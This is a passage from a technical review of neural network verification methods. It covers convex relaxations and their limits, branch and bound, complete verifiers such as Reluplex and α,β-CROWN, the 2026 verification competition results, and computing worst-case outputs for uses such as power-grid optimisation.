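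Their method also handles smooth activation functions. With 300 seconds per question, it gave nearly tight bounds on the error rates of image classifiers with these activations when each pixel could change by up to two brightness steps. They also applied it to networks that used GitHub commit histories to predict whether a repository would pass 40 commits in 250 days. They bounded how many times the prediction could switch if the input features moved by up to 3% at each time step. This upper bound is informative even if the true maximum is somewhat lower.

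### The convex relaxation barrier

For the one-input curve, the best slopes and the triangle relaxation both give a lower bound of −5.5, which is 4.5 below the minimum of −1. The middle ReLU causes the whole gap. At x = 7 its output is 2, but the triangle allows 3.5, and f multiplies the excess by 3. When the curve is raised by 3, it satisfies its property, but the best bound is still negative, at −2.5. A better algorithm would not help, because the triangle is already the smallest convex region around a single ReLU's graph.

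Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) made this a general objection in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They proved that the same ceiling limits the bounds from all methods that relax each layer's activation functions separately, including CROWN and the dual approach of Dvijotham and colleagues. For ReLU networks, the ceiling is the bound given by the linear program with triangle relaxations. It also applies to α-CROWN, which outperforms only linear programs with poor ranges.

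Salman and colleagues computed the ceiling to find out whether it matters in practice. They solved linear programs to find the range of every ReLU input before bounding the output, and the experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. They estimated each classifier's robust error, which is the share of test images that it misclassifies either as given or after some permitted change. An attack gives a lower bound on this share and a verifier gives an upper bound.

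The results below are for handwritten digits and networks with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs each. The exact solver had an hour per image, and where it ran out of time, its figures are also upper bounds.

| How the network was trained | Allowed change per pixel | Attack (lower bound) | Exact solver | Best layer-wise relaxation | Fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.02 | 10.06% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
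| Ordinary training | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Training on attacks | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Training to be verifiable | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the first row, the exact solver proved robustness for about 13% of the test images where even the best relaxation failed. Those images had positive margins that no method of this family could have detected. On ten images from each dataset, Salman and colleagues also compared the largest change they could prove safe with the smallest change at which an attack succeeded. For digit classifiers not trained to be verifiable, the smallest successful change was 1.5 to 5 times the largest one proved safe. That ratio somewhat overstates the looseness of the bounds, since a better attack might succeed with a smaller change.

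One reply is to train the network so that a quickly computed bound works well. Wong and Kolter's method does this, and the network trained with it, in the last row of the table, has a gap to the exact result of less than three percentage points. Salman and colleagues themselves cite work from 2018 in which training with interval arithmetic, the loosest bound of all, produced some of the best verified classifiers of its time. This is a good answer for someone who can still choose the network, but it doesn't help verify one that already exists.

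### Relaxing several neurons together

The barrier applies only to methods that relax each activation function separately and use only the range of its input. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it with a relaxation that still handles one neuron at a time but uses the individual values feeding into a ReLU, rather than only the range of their weighted sum. A fast propagation method based on this relaxation outperformed the best possible method under the barrier.

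Another way is to relax several neurons together. In the one-input curve, the ReLUs at 5 and 7 depend on the same x, and for every x between 0 and 10

4·ReLU(x − 7) − 3·ReLU(x − 5) ≥ −6x/7

Adding this inequality to the triangles raises the bound from −5.5 to about −1.57. This proves the property for the raised curve, whose bound becomes 1.43. A joint relaxation of all three ReLUs would give exactly −1, but finding the tightest joint relaxation of a whole network is no easier than the original problem. In practice, verifiers therefore have to choose which neurons to group.

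Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, group only two or three neurons at a time. They choose the neurons with a scoring rule adapted from branch and bound, which uses similar scores to decide which neuron to split. The groups have to be small because the number of combinations to consider grows from 4 for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four. In their worked example, a standard linear method gives a lower bound of −0.15 on the output. Adding eight joint inequalities on one pair of neurons raises the bound to 0.1, which proves the property. Relaxing a second pair as well takes 12 inequalities and brings no further improvement.

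Adding the method to Marabou, an established verifier, changed only the bounds that Marabou computes before it starts splitting. Out of 344 robustness questions about digit classifiers, Marabou solved 202 with its usual bounds, 301 with partial grouping of neurons, and 94 with full grouping, which groups nearly all neurons. Each question had a limit of 14,100 seconds, and full grouping usually used too much of it. The gain from partial grouping was uneven, since 65 of the 99 extra solutions came from one network, and the usual bounds were faster on many easy questions. On one network with multiplication and softmax units, full grouping did best and solved all 36 questions.

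### Semidefinite bounds

Semidefinite relaxations constrain all the neurons jointly. They use a different description of a ReLU, with the conditions v ≥ 0, v ≥ t and v(v − t) = 0. The last condition forces v to be either 0 or t. It contains products of unknowns, so the relaxation treats each product of two quantities in the network as a new unknown and arranges these products in a matrix M. If the products came from actual values, each entry of M would be the product of two numbers from a single list. This is hard to enforce, so the relaxation requires only one of its consequences, that M is positive semidefinite, meaning that q·Mq ≥ 0 for every list of numbers q.

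*(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) studies a tighter version, which writes each ReLU input as a positive part minus a negative part, at least one of which is zero. In the toy network, v₁ and v₂ are the two parts of x₁ + x₂. The parts are all non-negative, so any product of them is too, and the doubly non-negative relaxation requires every entry in M to be non-negative. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which dropping this requirement led to relative errors between 100 and 10,000.

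This method is hard to scale because M has about n² entries for n neurons. In one test, a standard solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. Zhang and colleagues therefore build M from a matrix with only two columns, so the number of unknowns grows in proportion to n. For random networks with two inputs and ten hidden ReLUs, the result matched the exact minimum in 95% of cases.

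This shortcut gives up the main advantage of the dual approach. The smaller problem is no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a local minimum whose value is higher than f*. The value is a proven lower bound only once a separate calculation certifies that it is the global minimum of the relaxed problem. Zhang and colleagues provide such a calculation, which never certified a wrong solution in their tests. But as they ran it, the calculation was itself a semidefinite program as large as the one they were trying to avoid. They leave to future work a faster version and the question of whether the relaxation stays this tight on larger, trained networks.

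Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that standard semidefinite relaxations become impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons, whereas linear bound propagation scales to millions. Their method combines the two by carrying linear bounds backwards, as CROWN does, but using semidefinite conditions to choose the lines.

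The method is designed for domains that limit the Euclidean size of a change to the input, so the permitted inputs form a ball. The corners of a box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, which is about 55 times for an image of 3,072 numbers. A layer of weights stretches and tilts the ball. An earlier version of the method enclosed the result in an untilted shape, but the new version keeps the tilt. On five image classifiers, the new version raised verified accuracy, the share of images classified correctly with a proof of robustness, by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods. The gain is probably smaller when the domain is a box, because the input ranges then describe the domain exactly.

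### When the bound stays below zero

A lower bound cannot refute a property, even when it equals the true minimum. In the toy network, the triangle relaxation gives f ≥ −1 for the false property y > −3, and −1 is the exact minimum. Interval arithmetic gave f ≥ −3 for the true property y > −5. The two negative bounds alone don't show which property is false and which bound is loose, so a verifier that computes only lower bounds must answer "unknown" to both.

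## The view that only the sign needs deciding

Many researchers want a verifier to prove or disprove every property it is given, because "unknown" is little help to someone who has to decide whether a network may steer an aircraft. They require it to determine only the sign of the minimum f*.

The argument for this view is that users ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether the "clear of conflict" score can ever exceed 1,500. If it can, the verifier returns an input for which it does, and the user can easily check that input. Finding the exact value of f* would not then change the answer.

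Katz and colleagues built Reluplex on this reasoning. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, first finds values that satisfy all the constraints and then improves them until an objective is as low as possible. Reluplex skips the second phase, because any counterexample refutes the property, however mild the violation. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) likewise reduces verification to finding the sign of the minimum.

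### Branch and bound

The usual way to get a definite answer is branch and bound, which Ailsa Land and Alison Doig published in 1960 for optimisation problems with whole-number unknowns. Bunel and colleagues set it out for neural networks. The search keeps a list of open parts of the domain, each with a lower bound on f, and the lowest value of f found so far, U, which starts at infinity. It then repeats five steps:

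1. Choose an open part. Bunel and colleagues take the one with the smallest lower bound.
2. Split it into smaller parts that together cover it.
3. For each new part, compute a lower bound with a relaxation and evaluate f at some input. If that value is below U, it becomes the new U.
4. Discard every part whose lower bound is above U, since f cannot reach its minimum there.
5. Set L to the smallest lower bound among the open parts.

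L is the smallest of the lower bounds on the open parts. The minimum lies in one of these parts and may lie in the one with the smallest bound, so only L is certain to be a lower bound on f* over the whole domain. f* is therefore always between L and U, and a search for the minimum itself runs until L and U are nearly equal.

Bunel and colleagues decide only the sign by changing the starting value of U from infinity to 0. Step 4 then discards every part whose lower bound is positive, because it can't contain a counterexample. The search returns "no" as soon as it finds an input where f is negative, and "yes" when no open parts remain. Instead of computing a lower bound for each part, the verifier can check whether the relaxed problem has any solution with f ≤ 0, and discard the part if it has none.

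For the toy network, the property is y > −5, so f = y + 5, and interval arithmetic on the whole square gives f ≥ −3. Suppose the verifier halves the range of x₁. When x₁ is between 0 and 2, t₁ is between −2 and 4 and t₂ is between −4 and 2. Then v₁ is at most 4 and v₂ is at most 2, so f ≥ 5 − 6 = −1. By symmetry, the other half has the same bound. Since this bound is negative, both halves stay open.

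Halving the range of x₂ as well gives four quadrants. Where both inputs are at least 0, t₂ is never positive, so v₂ = 0 and f ≥ 5 − 4 = 1. The opposite quadrant gives the same bound with the two ReLUs exchanged. In the other two quadrants, t₁ and t₂ both range from −2 to 2, so v₁ and v₂ are at most 2 and f is at least 1. All four bounds are positive, which proves the property after seven bound calculations.

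A larger margin would have made the proof shorter. For y > −7, every value of f is 2 higher, so both halves have a bound of 1 and the search ends after three calculations. This proves that f is at least 1, although f* is 3. A search for the minimum would have had to continue to the quadrants. The false property y > −3 takes even less work to decide, because running the network at the corner (2, 2) gives f = −1 and the search can stop without computing any bounds.

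Even an interrupted search can prove a lower bound. If the search on y > −5 had run out of time after bounding the halves, L would have been −1, which proves that y is at least −6 everywhere. A verifier that reports only "yes", "no" or "unknown" omits this bound.

With U fixed at 0, the order in which the search handles the parts does not affect the length of a proof, provided the splitting rule depends only on the part being split. Every part without a positive bound must eventually be split. The order matters when the property is false, because with a good order the search finds a counterexample sooner.

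### Splitting on inputs or on ReLUs

Halving input ranges is simple, and the bounds tighten as the boxes shrink. But if f* is exactly zero, the search may never end, because the box that contains the lowest point can never get a positive lower bound and no input gives a negative value.

The alternative is to split on the state of a ReLU, which much of the literature calls its phase. One part gets the constraints t ≥ 0 and v = t, and the other gets t ≤ 0 and v = 0. Each split removes one non-linearity, so once every ReLU in a part has a fixed state, f is linear there and a linear program finds its exact minimum. The search must therefore end, though with n ReLUs it may have to visit 2ⁿ such parts.

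In the toy network, a single split of this kind is enough. If t₁ ≥ 0, then t₂ = −t₁ is at most 0, so v₂ = 0 and f = 5 − t₁, which is at least 1. The case t₁ ≤ 0 is symmetric. Interval arithmetic would miss this because it ignores the link between t₁ and t₂. Splitting on ReLUs therefore needs a bounding method that can use constraints on values inside the network. Linear programs can include such constraints directly. The α,β-CROWN team added this ability to fast bound propagation with a method called β-CROWN.

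### Reluplex and Planet

Reluplex and Planet, two complete verifiers from 2017, search for values that meet every condition a counterexample must satisfy, rather than for a minimum. A counterexample to y > −5 must have inputs between −2 and 2, satisfy the weighted sums and both ReLU equations, and give a y of at most −5. If no values meet all these conditions, the property holds.

Reluplex treats the input t and the output v of each ReLU as separate unknowns and lets them temporarily violate the ReLU equation v = max(0, t). Bunel and colleagues trace its first steps on the toy network. All variables start at zero, which violates only y ≤ −5. Reluplex repairs linear constraints first, here by setting v₁ = 1, v₂ = 4 and y = −5. Both ReLU equations now fail, since t₁ and t₂ are still 0. Setting t₂ = 4 repairs the second ReLU but breaks the sum that defines t₂, so Reluplex moves both network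 inputs to −2. That makes t₁ = −4, so the first ReLU equation requires v₁ = 0, but v₁ is still 1.

Such repairs could repeat indefinitely, so Reluplex splits on a ReLU it has repaired too often. One split settles the toy problem. If the first ReLU is inactive, v₁ is 0 and v₂ would have to be at least 5, above its limit of 4. If it is active, t₂ is at most 0, so v₂ is 0 and v₁ would have to be at least 5, also too high. Katz and colleagues split only as a last resort because encoding every ReLU as an either-or choice from the start had worked only for very small networks.

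Planet, by Ruediger Ehlers, assigns states to the ReLUs one at a time. After each assignment, it uses the triangle relaxation to check whether a counterexample is still possible, and backtracks if not. Both tools also record combinations of states that led to a contradiction, so they can rule out other parts of the search with the same combination.

Bunel and colleagues classify both tools as branch and bound. Both split the problem on ReLU states and discard a subproblem when its relaxation has no solution with f ≤ 0, which amounts to finding a positive lower bound. Reluplex's repairs serve as the search for an upper bound below zero.

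This view also shows that neither tool ranks its open parts. Planet has no rule for choosing the next ReLU and returns a counterexample only after it has fixed the state of every ReLU. In Bunel and colleagues' tests on the ACAS Xu networks, Planet settled none of the questions for which a counterexample existed.

### What the 2020 experiments found

Bunel and colleagues then combined bounding and splitting rules in new ways. They compared the resulting verifiers with Reluplex, Planet and a general-purpose solver for mixed integer programs, in which each ReLU's state is an unknown that must be 0 or 1. Each run used one processor core and, in most tests, had a two-hour limit. The new verifiers had some advantage because they solved linear programs with Gurobi, which may be faster than the GLPK solver in Reluplex and Planet.

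On 188 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex settled 79.26% within two hours. The best new verifier, BaBSB, settled 98.40% within one hour and reached 79.26% about a hundred times faster than Reluplex. BaBSB splits a problem by halving the range of one input. To choose the input, it computes quick bounds for the two halves that each possible split would produce, and picks the input whose worse half has the highest bound. This method needed about a tenth as many parts as always halving the widest range.

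BaBSB took an average of 1.81 seconds to examine each part, compared with 0.30 for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet. It still outperformed both because its tighter bounds and better splits left far fewer parts to examine.

This approach worked poorly on larger networks. Bunel and colleagues tested classifiers of handwritten digits with 784 inputs and either 1,226 or 4,804 ReLUs, where trying every input before each split is slow. In a trial on easy questions with a limit of 100 seconds, Reluplex and Planet answered none and BaBSB answered few. Another of the new verifiers also answered none, because it took too long to recompute the tightest available bounds for every part.

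BaBSR, which splits on ReLUs and accepts looser bounds, performed best on these classifiers. It uses one backward pass to estimate how much fixing each undecided ReLU would improve the bound, then splits on the ReLU with the highest estimate. The mixed-integer solver did slightly better on the hardest questions about the smaller network. Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's estimates become unreliable after many splits.

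They also built 81 networks that expose a weakness of such scores. Each contains two identical copies of a random network, subtracts one copy's output from the other's and adds a positive constant. The final output always equals the constant, so the property f > 0 is true. But the two copies have matching ReLUs, so fixing one ReLU has effects on others that BaBSR's score ignores. The mixed-integer solver did best on these networks, and Reluplex reported false counterexamples.

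A smaller test used the problems about odd and even digits described earlier, in which Bunel and colleagues could set the margin. Problems with a large margin in either direction were easy, and those with f* near zero were much harder, as expected from the toy network. The set had only 27 networks, and Bunel and colleagues warn against generalising from it.

### Faster searches since 2020

Later work kept the framework and sped up its parts. De Palma and colleagues moved the bounding to graphics processors, solving hundreds of linear programs at once, and developed a better rule for choosing ReLUs. On robustness questions, these changes cut average times by factors of up to 50 compared with earlier complete verifiers.

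In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou and colleagues shrink parts of the domain as well as splitting them. The one-input curve from the first section, raised by 3 so that its minimum is 2, shows the idea. With slopes of 1 and 0 for the first and last ReLUs, the linear bound from the previous section becomes

f(x) ≥ 1 − x/2, for x between 0 and 10

A counterexample needs f(x) ≤ 0, which is possible only if x is at least 2, so the verifier can drop everything below 2. On the shorter interval, the line above the middle ReLU fits more closely, and the bound improves to f(x) ≥ 4.75 − 0.875x. This leaves only inputs of about 5.43 or more. There the first two ReLUs are always active, so f(x) ≥ 16 − 2x, which leaves only inputs from 8 to 10. On that interval f(x) is exactly 2x − 12, which is at least 4, so the property is proved without splitting.

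These cuts remove more inputs when the search only has to decide the sign. A search for the minimum can drop only inputs where f exceeds the lowest value found so far, and on this curve that value is never below 2.

In large networks, even recomputing the bounds after each cut is slow. Zhou and colleagues therefore store the linear bounds and re-evaluate them on the smaller box. In their example, this takes 0.3 seconds per part instead of 10. In the best cases, their method reduced the number of parts by 96%.

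### The 2026 competition

The yearly verification competition's scoring closely follows the yes-or-no view. As Ladner and colleagues describe, a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout. It gets no extra points for reporting a margin or for finishing before the time limit. One wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones, so guessing raises a tool's score only if more than 93.75% of the guesses are right.

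The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The main track had 24 benchmarks, so a perfect score would have been 2,400. The nine highest-scoring tools were:

| Tool | Score | Questions settled | Share of 3,373 | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 92.1% | 0 |
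| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 78.2% | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 59.0% | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 52.7% | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 60.7% | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 49.7% | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 46.0% | 14 |

Some tools entered only some of the benchmarks, which lowers their scores and shares. Bright, for example, settled more questions than NNV or CORA but entered only 11 benchmarks. According to the organisers, the best performers combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. Vibecheck, which came second, was a new tool that its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

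Reluplex ran for days on the ACAS Xu networks in 2017, but they are now easy to check. The top three tools settled all 186 questions in the benchmark within the limit of 116 seconds each, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

Verifiers still can't settle some other questions, even about image classifiers trained to be verifiable. Before the competition, one of the organisers, Konstantin Kaulen, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six such classifiers. It failed to settle 2,994 of them within 1,000 seconds each. For one classifier, it left 14.33% of the questions unsettled. Kaulen then chose 60 questions for a benchmark, including 18 of the unsettled ones. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60.

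The results also weaken the argument that yes-or-no answers are easy to check. A "no" comes with a counterexample that can be checked, but a "yes", reported as "holds", comes with no comparable evidence. SobolBox, which came twelfth, samples inputs, searches for lower values around the most promising ones and often answers "holds" if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still credited SobolBox with 204 of them, because the organisers accept "holds" unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

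The penalty discourages this approach. On a benchmark of image generators, SobolBox earned 190 points for 19 correct answers and lost 300 for two wrong ones. But a false "holds" incurs no penalty if nobody finds the counterexample. Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal is to require tools to supply a proof with every "holds".

### Using the size of the bounds to find the sign

A yes-or-no search computes many numbers but uses only their signs. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, found that using the sizes of these numbers can shorten the search. The lower bound usually rises as a verifier fixes the states of more ReLUs, and at some depth it becomes positive and the verifier can discard the part. Their method, BMINER, tries to jump to that depth instead of recomputing the bound after every split, as an ordinary search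 does.

The gradient version of BMINER extrapolates the bound linearly. Suppose the bound is −6 before any splits and −4 after four. It has risen by 0.5 per split, so it should reach zero after 12 splits in total. BMINER fixes 12 ReLUs at once and computes the resulting bound. If the bound is still negative, it extrapolates again from the new value.

If the bound is positive, BMINER looks for the smallest depth at which it is already positive. Each of the 12 fixed states has an opposite that the verifier must still examine, so if eight states are enough, it has four fewer opposites to examine. A simpler version of BMINER ignores the size of the bounds and looks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on splits ahead.

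The method would work best if the bound never fell after a split. De Palma and colleagues state that a part's bound is always at least as good as the bound of the part it came from. Ren and colleagues found exceptions in α,β-CROWN, which tunes its slopes again for each part and can end up with worse ones. On four of their five test networks, the bound never fell along 97% to 99% of the paths through the search, and on the fifth it never fell along 72.3% of them. These drops can slow the search but cannot cause a false proof, because BMINER discards a part only when its bound is positive.

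The tests covered 500 robustness questions, 100 for each of two digit classifiers and three classifiers of small colour photographs, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. The gradient version took between 17.0% and 29.2% less time on average than α,β-CROWN, depending on the network. On individual questions, it ranged from 44.7% less time to 16.7% more, and it can take longer when it jumps too far and has to go back. The simpler version took only about 4% less time, so most of the gain came from using the size of the bounds.

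The gradient version settled 385 of the 500 questions, against 371 for α,β-CROWN. Ren and colleagues also ran Oliva, a branch-and-bound tool that first searches the parts most likely to contain a counterexample. It settled only 328 questions but found 44 counterexamples, while BMINER found 12 and α,β-CROWN found 7.

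## The view that the minimum itself should be computed

BMINER uses the size of the bounds only to reach a yes-or-no answer sooner, but Strong and colleagues want the size itself. Their example is a car that steers by a camera image in which each pixel may be wrong by up to 5%. They ask "how drastically could the wheel mistakenly be turned?", which no single yes or no can answer.

A yes-or-no question needs a threshold chosen beforehand. Suppose an engineer asks whether the steering error always stays below 5 degrees, and the verifier returns an image that causes an error of 6. The verifier stopped at the first violation it found, so the worst error could be 6 degrees or 60. If the verifier had answered "yes", the worst error could be 4.9 degrees or 0.1. If f is 5 minus the error, its minimum f* in these four cases is −1, −55, 0.1 and 4.9, and the sign of f* shows only whether the error stays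 below 5 degrees.

Strong and colleagues also object to computing only bounds. If a relaxation proves only that the most extreme steering angle lies between −40 and 80 degrees, an engineer learns very little about the car. This example has no threshold, unlike cases where a bound already clears one and tightening it may be pointless.

Another use they mention is finding the input that most strongly activates a chosen neuron, to learn what the neuron responds to. Researchers already do this with local searches, which can miss that input.

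### Worst cases in megawatts

In electricity grids, for example, f* has physical units. A grid operator must repeatedly decide how much each generator should produce. Finding the cheapest choice that meets demand without overloading a generator or line is an optimisation problem called optimal power flow. Neural networks can approximate its solution about a hundred times faster than a conventional solver, but their answers are not guaranteed to stay within the generator and line limits.

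Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, computed how badly such networks could break the limits. They trained five networks, each with 150 ReLUs, for each of seven test grids. The grids had 9 to 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. If f is the smallest amount by which any generator stays within its limits, then a negative f* gives the worst violation in megawatts.

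The table compares these worst cases with the worst violations among the 100,000 training and test samples. All figures are in megawatts, and the violations are averages over five networks.

| Grid | Maximum load | Generators, worst sampled | Generators, computed worst | Lines, worst sampled | Lines, computed worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 315.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 57 buses | 1,250.8 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
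| 118 buses | 4,242.0 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 buses | 23,525.9 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

A yes-or-no check would return the same "no" for a violation of 2.8 megawatts as for one of 3,658.5. Average performance does not show how bad the worst case is either. On the 118-bus grid, the largest generator violation averaged 8.21 megawatts over the test samples, less than a hundredth of the computed worst case. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) describes the same pattern in the costs of schedules that networks produce for power plants. These can come within 1% of the cheapest schedule on average, while the worst cases are orders of magnitude further off.

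The size of the violation also shows whether a remedy is working. Venzke and colleagues found their worst cases at the edges of the input domain, so they tried each network on a narrower range of loads than it was trained on. On three grids, every worst case fell to less than a fifth of its original size when they restricted the loads to between 68% and 92% of their maximum. A yes-or-no verifier would have shown no progress until the violation disappeared.

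### Bisection

The simplest way to find f* is to run a yes-or-no verifier on a series of thresholds. The search starts with a lower bound L and an upper bound U, and the verifier checks whether f exceeds their midpoint m everywhere. If it does, m becomes the new L. If not, the value of f at the counterexample, which is at most m, becomes the new U. Each call at least halves the interval, so narrowing it to a width of ε takes at most log₂((U − L)/ε) calls, rounded up.

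For the one-input curve from the first section, the term-by-term bound gave L = −21 and the local minimum at x = 3 gave U = 1. The first midpoint is −10, and f exceeds it everywhere. f also exceeds the next two midpoints, −4.5 and −1.75, everywhere, but not the fourth, −0.375. If the verifier returns x = 7 as its counterexample, U falls to −1, so after four calls f* is known to lie between −1.75 and −1.

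Bisection over the steering range of −40 to 80 degrees needs at most 7 verifier calls to find the extreme angle to within 1 degree, 11 for 0.1 degrees and 21 for 0.0001. The calls get harder as the thresholds approach f*, though, because branch and bound takes longest when the margin is near zero. Each call also repeats much of the work of earlier ones, which is why Strong and colleagues describe the calls as "expensive and overlapping".

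Some calls may not finish in the time available. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, had this problem when they used bisection with α,β-CROWN to search for the largest violation on grids of up to 793 buses, using a fuller model that includes voltages. In their search, a proof lowers the upper end of the interval and a counterexample raises the lower end. When a call times out, their procedure raises the lower end without a counterexample. The upper end is still a proven upper bound on the violation, but the true worst case may be far below it.

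On the 793-bus grid, Giraud and colleagues limited each search to 300 seconds. For a network that predicts all the grid's voltages, the largest generator violation in 5,000 test samples was 0.75, in multiples of a fixed reference power, but the proven upper bound was 3,820. They attribute the gap to loose relaxations and the time limit. They then trained another network with a penalty on CROWN's upper bound on its worst violation. This lowered the proven upper bound to 4.66, while the largest sampled violation was about the same, at 0.76. The first network's bound resembles the steering range that Strong and colleagues consider uninformative.

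### Mixed-integer programs

A second route hands the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. Let t again be a ReLU's input and v its output, with proven limits l < 0 < u on t. The "big-M" encoding adds an unknown δ that must be either 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ t, v ≤ uδ and v ≤ t − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the third inequality forces v = 0, and the second then requires t ≤ 0, so the ReLU is inactive. If δ = 1, the second and fourth force v = t, and the first requires t ≥ 0, so the ReLU is active. The encoding is therefore exact. Everything else in the network is linear, so minimising f becomes a mixed-integer linear program.

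In the toy network with the property y > −5, f is 5 − v₁ − v₂, and there are four combinations of δ₁ and δ₂. If δ₁ and δ₂ are equal, t₁ and t₂ must both be 0 because t₂ = −t₁, so f is 5. If δ₁ and δ₂ differ, f can fall to 1, so the minimum is 1, as before.

Solvers avoid trying every combination by first letting δ take any value between 0 and 1. The two upper limits on v then allow the largest v when they are equal, at δ = (t − l)/(u − l), where both become the sloping side of the triangle relaxation. So solvers start from the same bound as the linear program with triangles and improve it by fixing the δs at 0 or 1, one after another.

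The name "big-M" refers to the constants that multiply δ and 1 − δ, here u and −l. They must be large enough not to exclude any value the network can produce, but making them larger than necessary weakens the starting bound. With limits of −4 and 4 in the toy network, that bound is f ≥ 1, which is exact. With limits of −100 and 100, it is f ≥ −95, so the solver starts much further from the same final answer.

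Venzke and colleagues used this encoding for their power-flow networks. They narrowed the limits with interval arithmetic, then linear programs, then mixed-integer programs. This took an average of 3.4 minutes on a laptop, and solving the programs for both kinds of violation took another 1.4 minutes. They ran all of these programs until the solver's upper and lower bounds met. As they point out, a solver that stops earlier still gives a valid bound on the worst violation.

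Finding how far a network's generator settings could be from the cheapest ones was much harder. It meant also encoding the conditions for a cheapest solution, which added more whole-number unknowns. This question and the matching one about cost took 25.6 minutes on average for the 118-bus grid. For the two largest grids, the solver did not finish within three hours.

Venzke and colleagues' claim to exactness has a weakness. To save time, they fixed the state of more than half of the ReLUs, those that were always active or always inactive in their 100,000 samples. The samples can't prove that these ReLUs never switch elsewhere in the domain. If some do, the true worst violations could be larger than the computed ones.

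### Branch and bound to a tolerance

Branch and bound can find the minimum directly if it keeps running after the sign is known. Bunel and colleagues stop their general version when the gap between the upper bound U and the lower bound L on the minimum is less than a small tolerance ε. The output at the input that gave U is then within ε of the output at the worst input in the domain.

For the toy property y > −5, evaluating f at (2, 2) gives the upper bound U = 1. Interval arithmetic gives the lower bound L = −3 on the whole square, −1 after one split and 1 on the four quadrants. With ε = 2, the search stops after three bound calculations and places f* between −1 and 1, which leaves the property undecided. This can happen only when f* is within ε of zero. With ε = 1, the search needs all seven calculations and finds that f* is exactly 1.

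Strong and colleagues built such a search into Marabou, a verifier based on Reluplex, and called the result MarabouOpt. MarabouOpt optimises the quantity of interest over each part's relaxed problem, instead of checking whether that problem allows a counterexample. If the solution satisfies every ReLU equation, it is the true optimum for that part.

Computing the optimum may take less work than deciding a property. Some verifiers, such as ExactReach, compute the exact set of possible outputs as a collection of convex pieces. Checking a property with ten inequalities then takes ten linear programs per piece, while finding the largest value of one linear function takes only one. Strong and colleagues therefore expect some optimisation problems to be easier than the corresponding verification problems, although the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

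They compared MarabouOpt with bisection, which called ordinary Marabou until the interval was narrower than 0.0001, and with MIPVerify, which uses a mixed-integer program. In two sets of questions, the task was to find an extreme output. One set involved small networks that use a 16 × 8 pixel camera image to estimate an aircraft's distance from a runway's centre line, and the other involved differences between ACAS Xu scores. In the remaining two sets, the task was to find the smallest harmful change to an input. Each question had a limit of two hours on one processor. The table gives the number solved and, in brackets, the total time spent on solved questions.

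| Questions | Number | MIPVerify | Bisection | MarabouOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway, extreme output | 180 | 180 (3,150 s) | 120 (20,237 s) | 126 (6,144 s) |
| ACAS Xu, extreme output | 180 | 90 (1,169 s) | 82 (107,422 s) | 97 (61,864 s) |
| ACAS Xu, smallest change | 225 | 138 (300,558 s) | 123 (504,615 s) | 174 (226,431 s) |
| Digits, smallest change | 200 | 61 (99,127 s) | 29 (53,301 s) | 14 (13,209 s) |

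The times are only roughly comparable, because each tool solved a different set of questions. On the runway networks, MarabouOpt solved six more questions than bisection in less than a third of the time. Bisection did better on the digits, which Strong and colleagues did not explain. MarabouOpt and MIPVerify had different strengths, with 86 questions solved only by MIPVerify and 36 only by MarabouOpt. Together, the three tools solved 522 of the 785 questions.

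These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the experiments ran without graphics processors and before Marabou gained tighter bound propagation. The comparison with gradient searches remains more relevant. On the extreme-output questions, three such searches typically took less than half a second and often came close to the exact optimum, but sometimes fell well short of it. Strong and colleagues accept that such a value may be "close enough" for someone who doesn't need a guarantee.

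The verifier α,β-CROWN can also search for the minimum. In their 2026 tutorial on it, Li, Zhong and colleagues describe a "minimize" mode that runs branch and bound, using gradient searches for upper bounds and linear bound propagation for lower ones. It stops when it has used up its computing budget. If the gap between the bounds is small by then, the result is provably close to optimal.

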